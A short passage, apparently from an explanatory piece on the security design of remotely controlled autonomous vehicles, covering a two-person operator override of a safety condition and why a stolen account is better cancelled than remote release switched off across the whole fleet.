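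This condition depends on the vehicle recognising that it is in a dangerous place. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing without detecting the rails would reject the command that could save it. The company could let a senior operator override the condition with a colleague's approval. This would bring back some of the risk, but only through the few accounts with that permission.

Withdrawing a function in an emergency needs similar care. If a company discovers a stolen login and switches off remote release for the whole fleet, every vehicle that stops afterwards will stay stopped until somebody reaches it. That could give an attacker who only wanted to block the roads what they were after. It is safer to be able to cancel the stolen account within seconds and leave the function running for everyone else, with technicians ready in case the intruder has got beyond that account.
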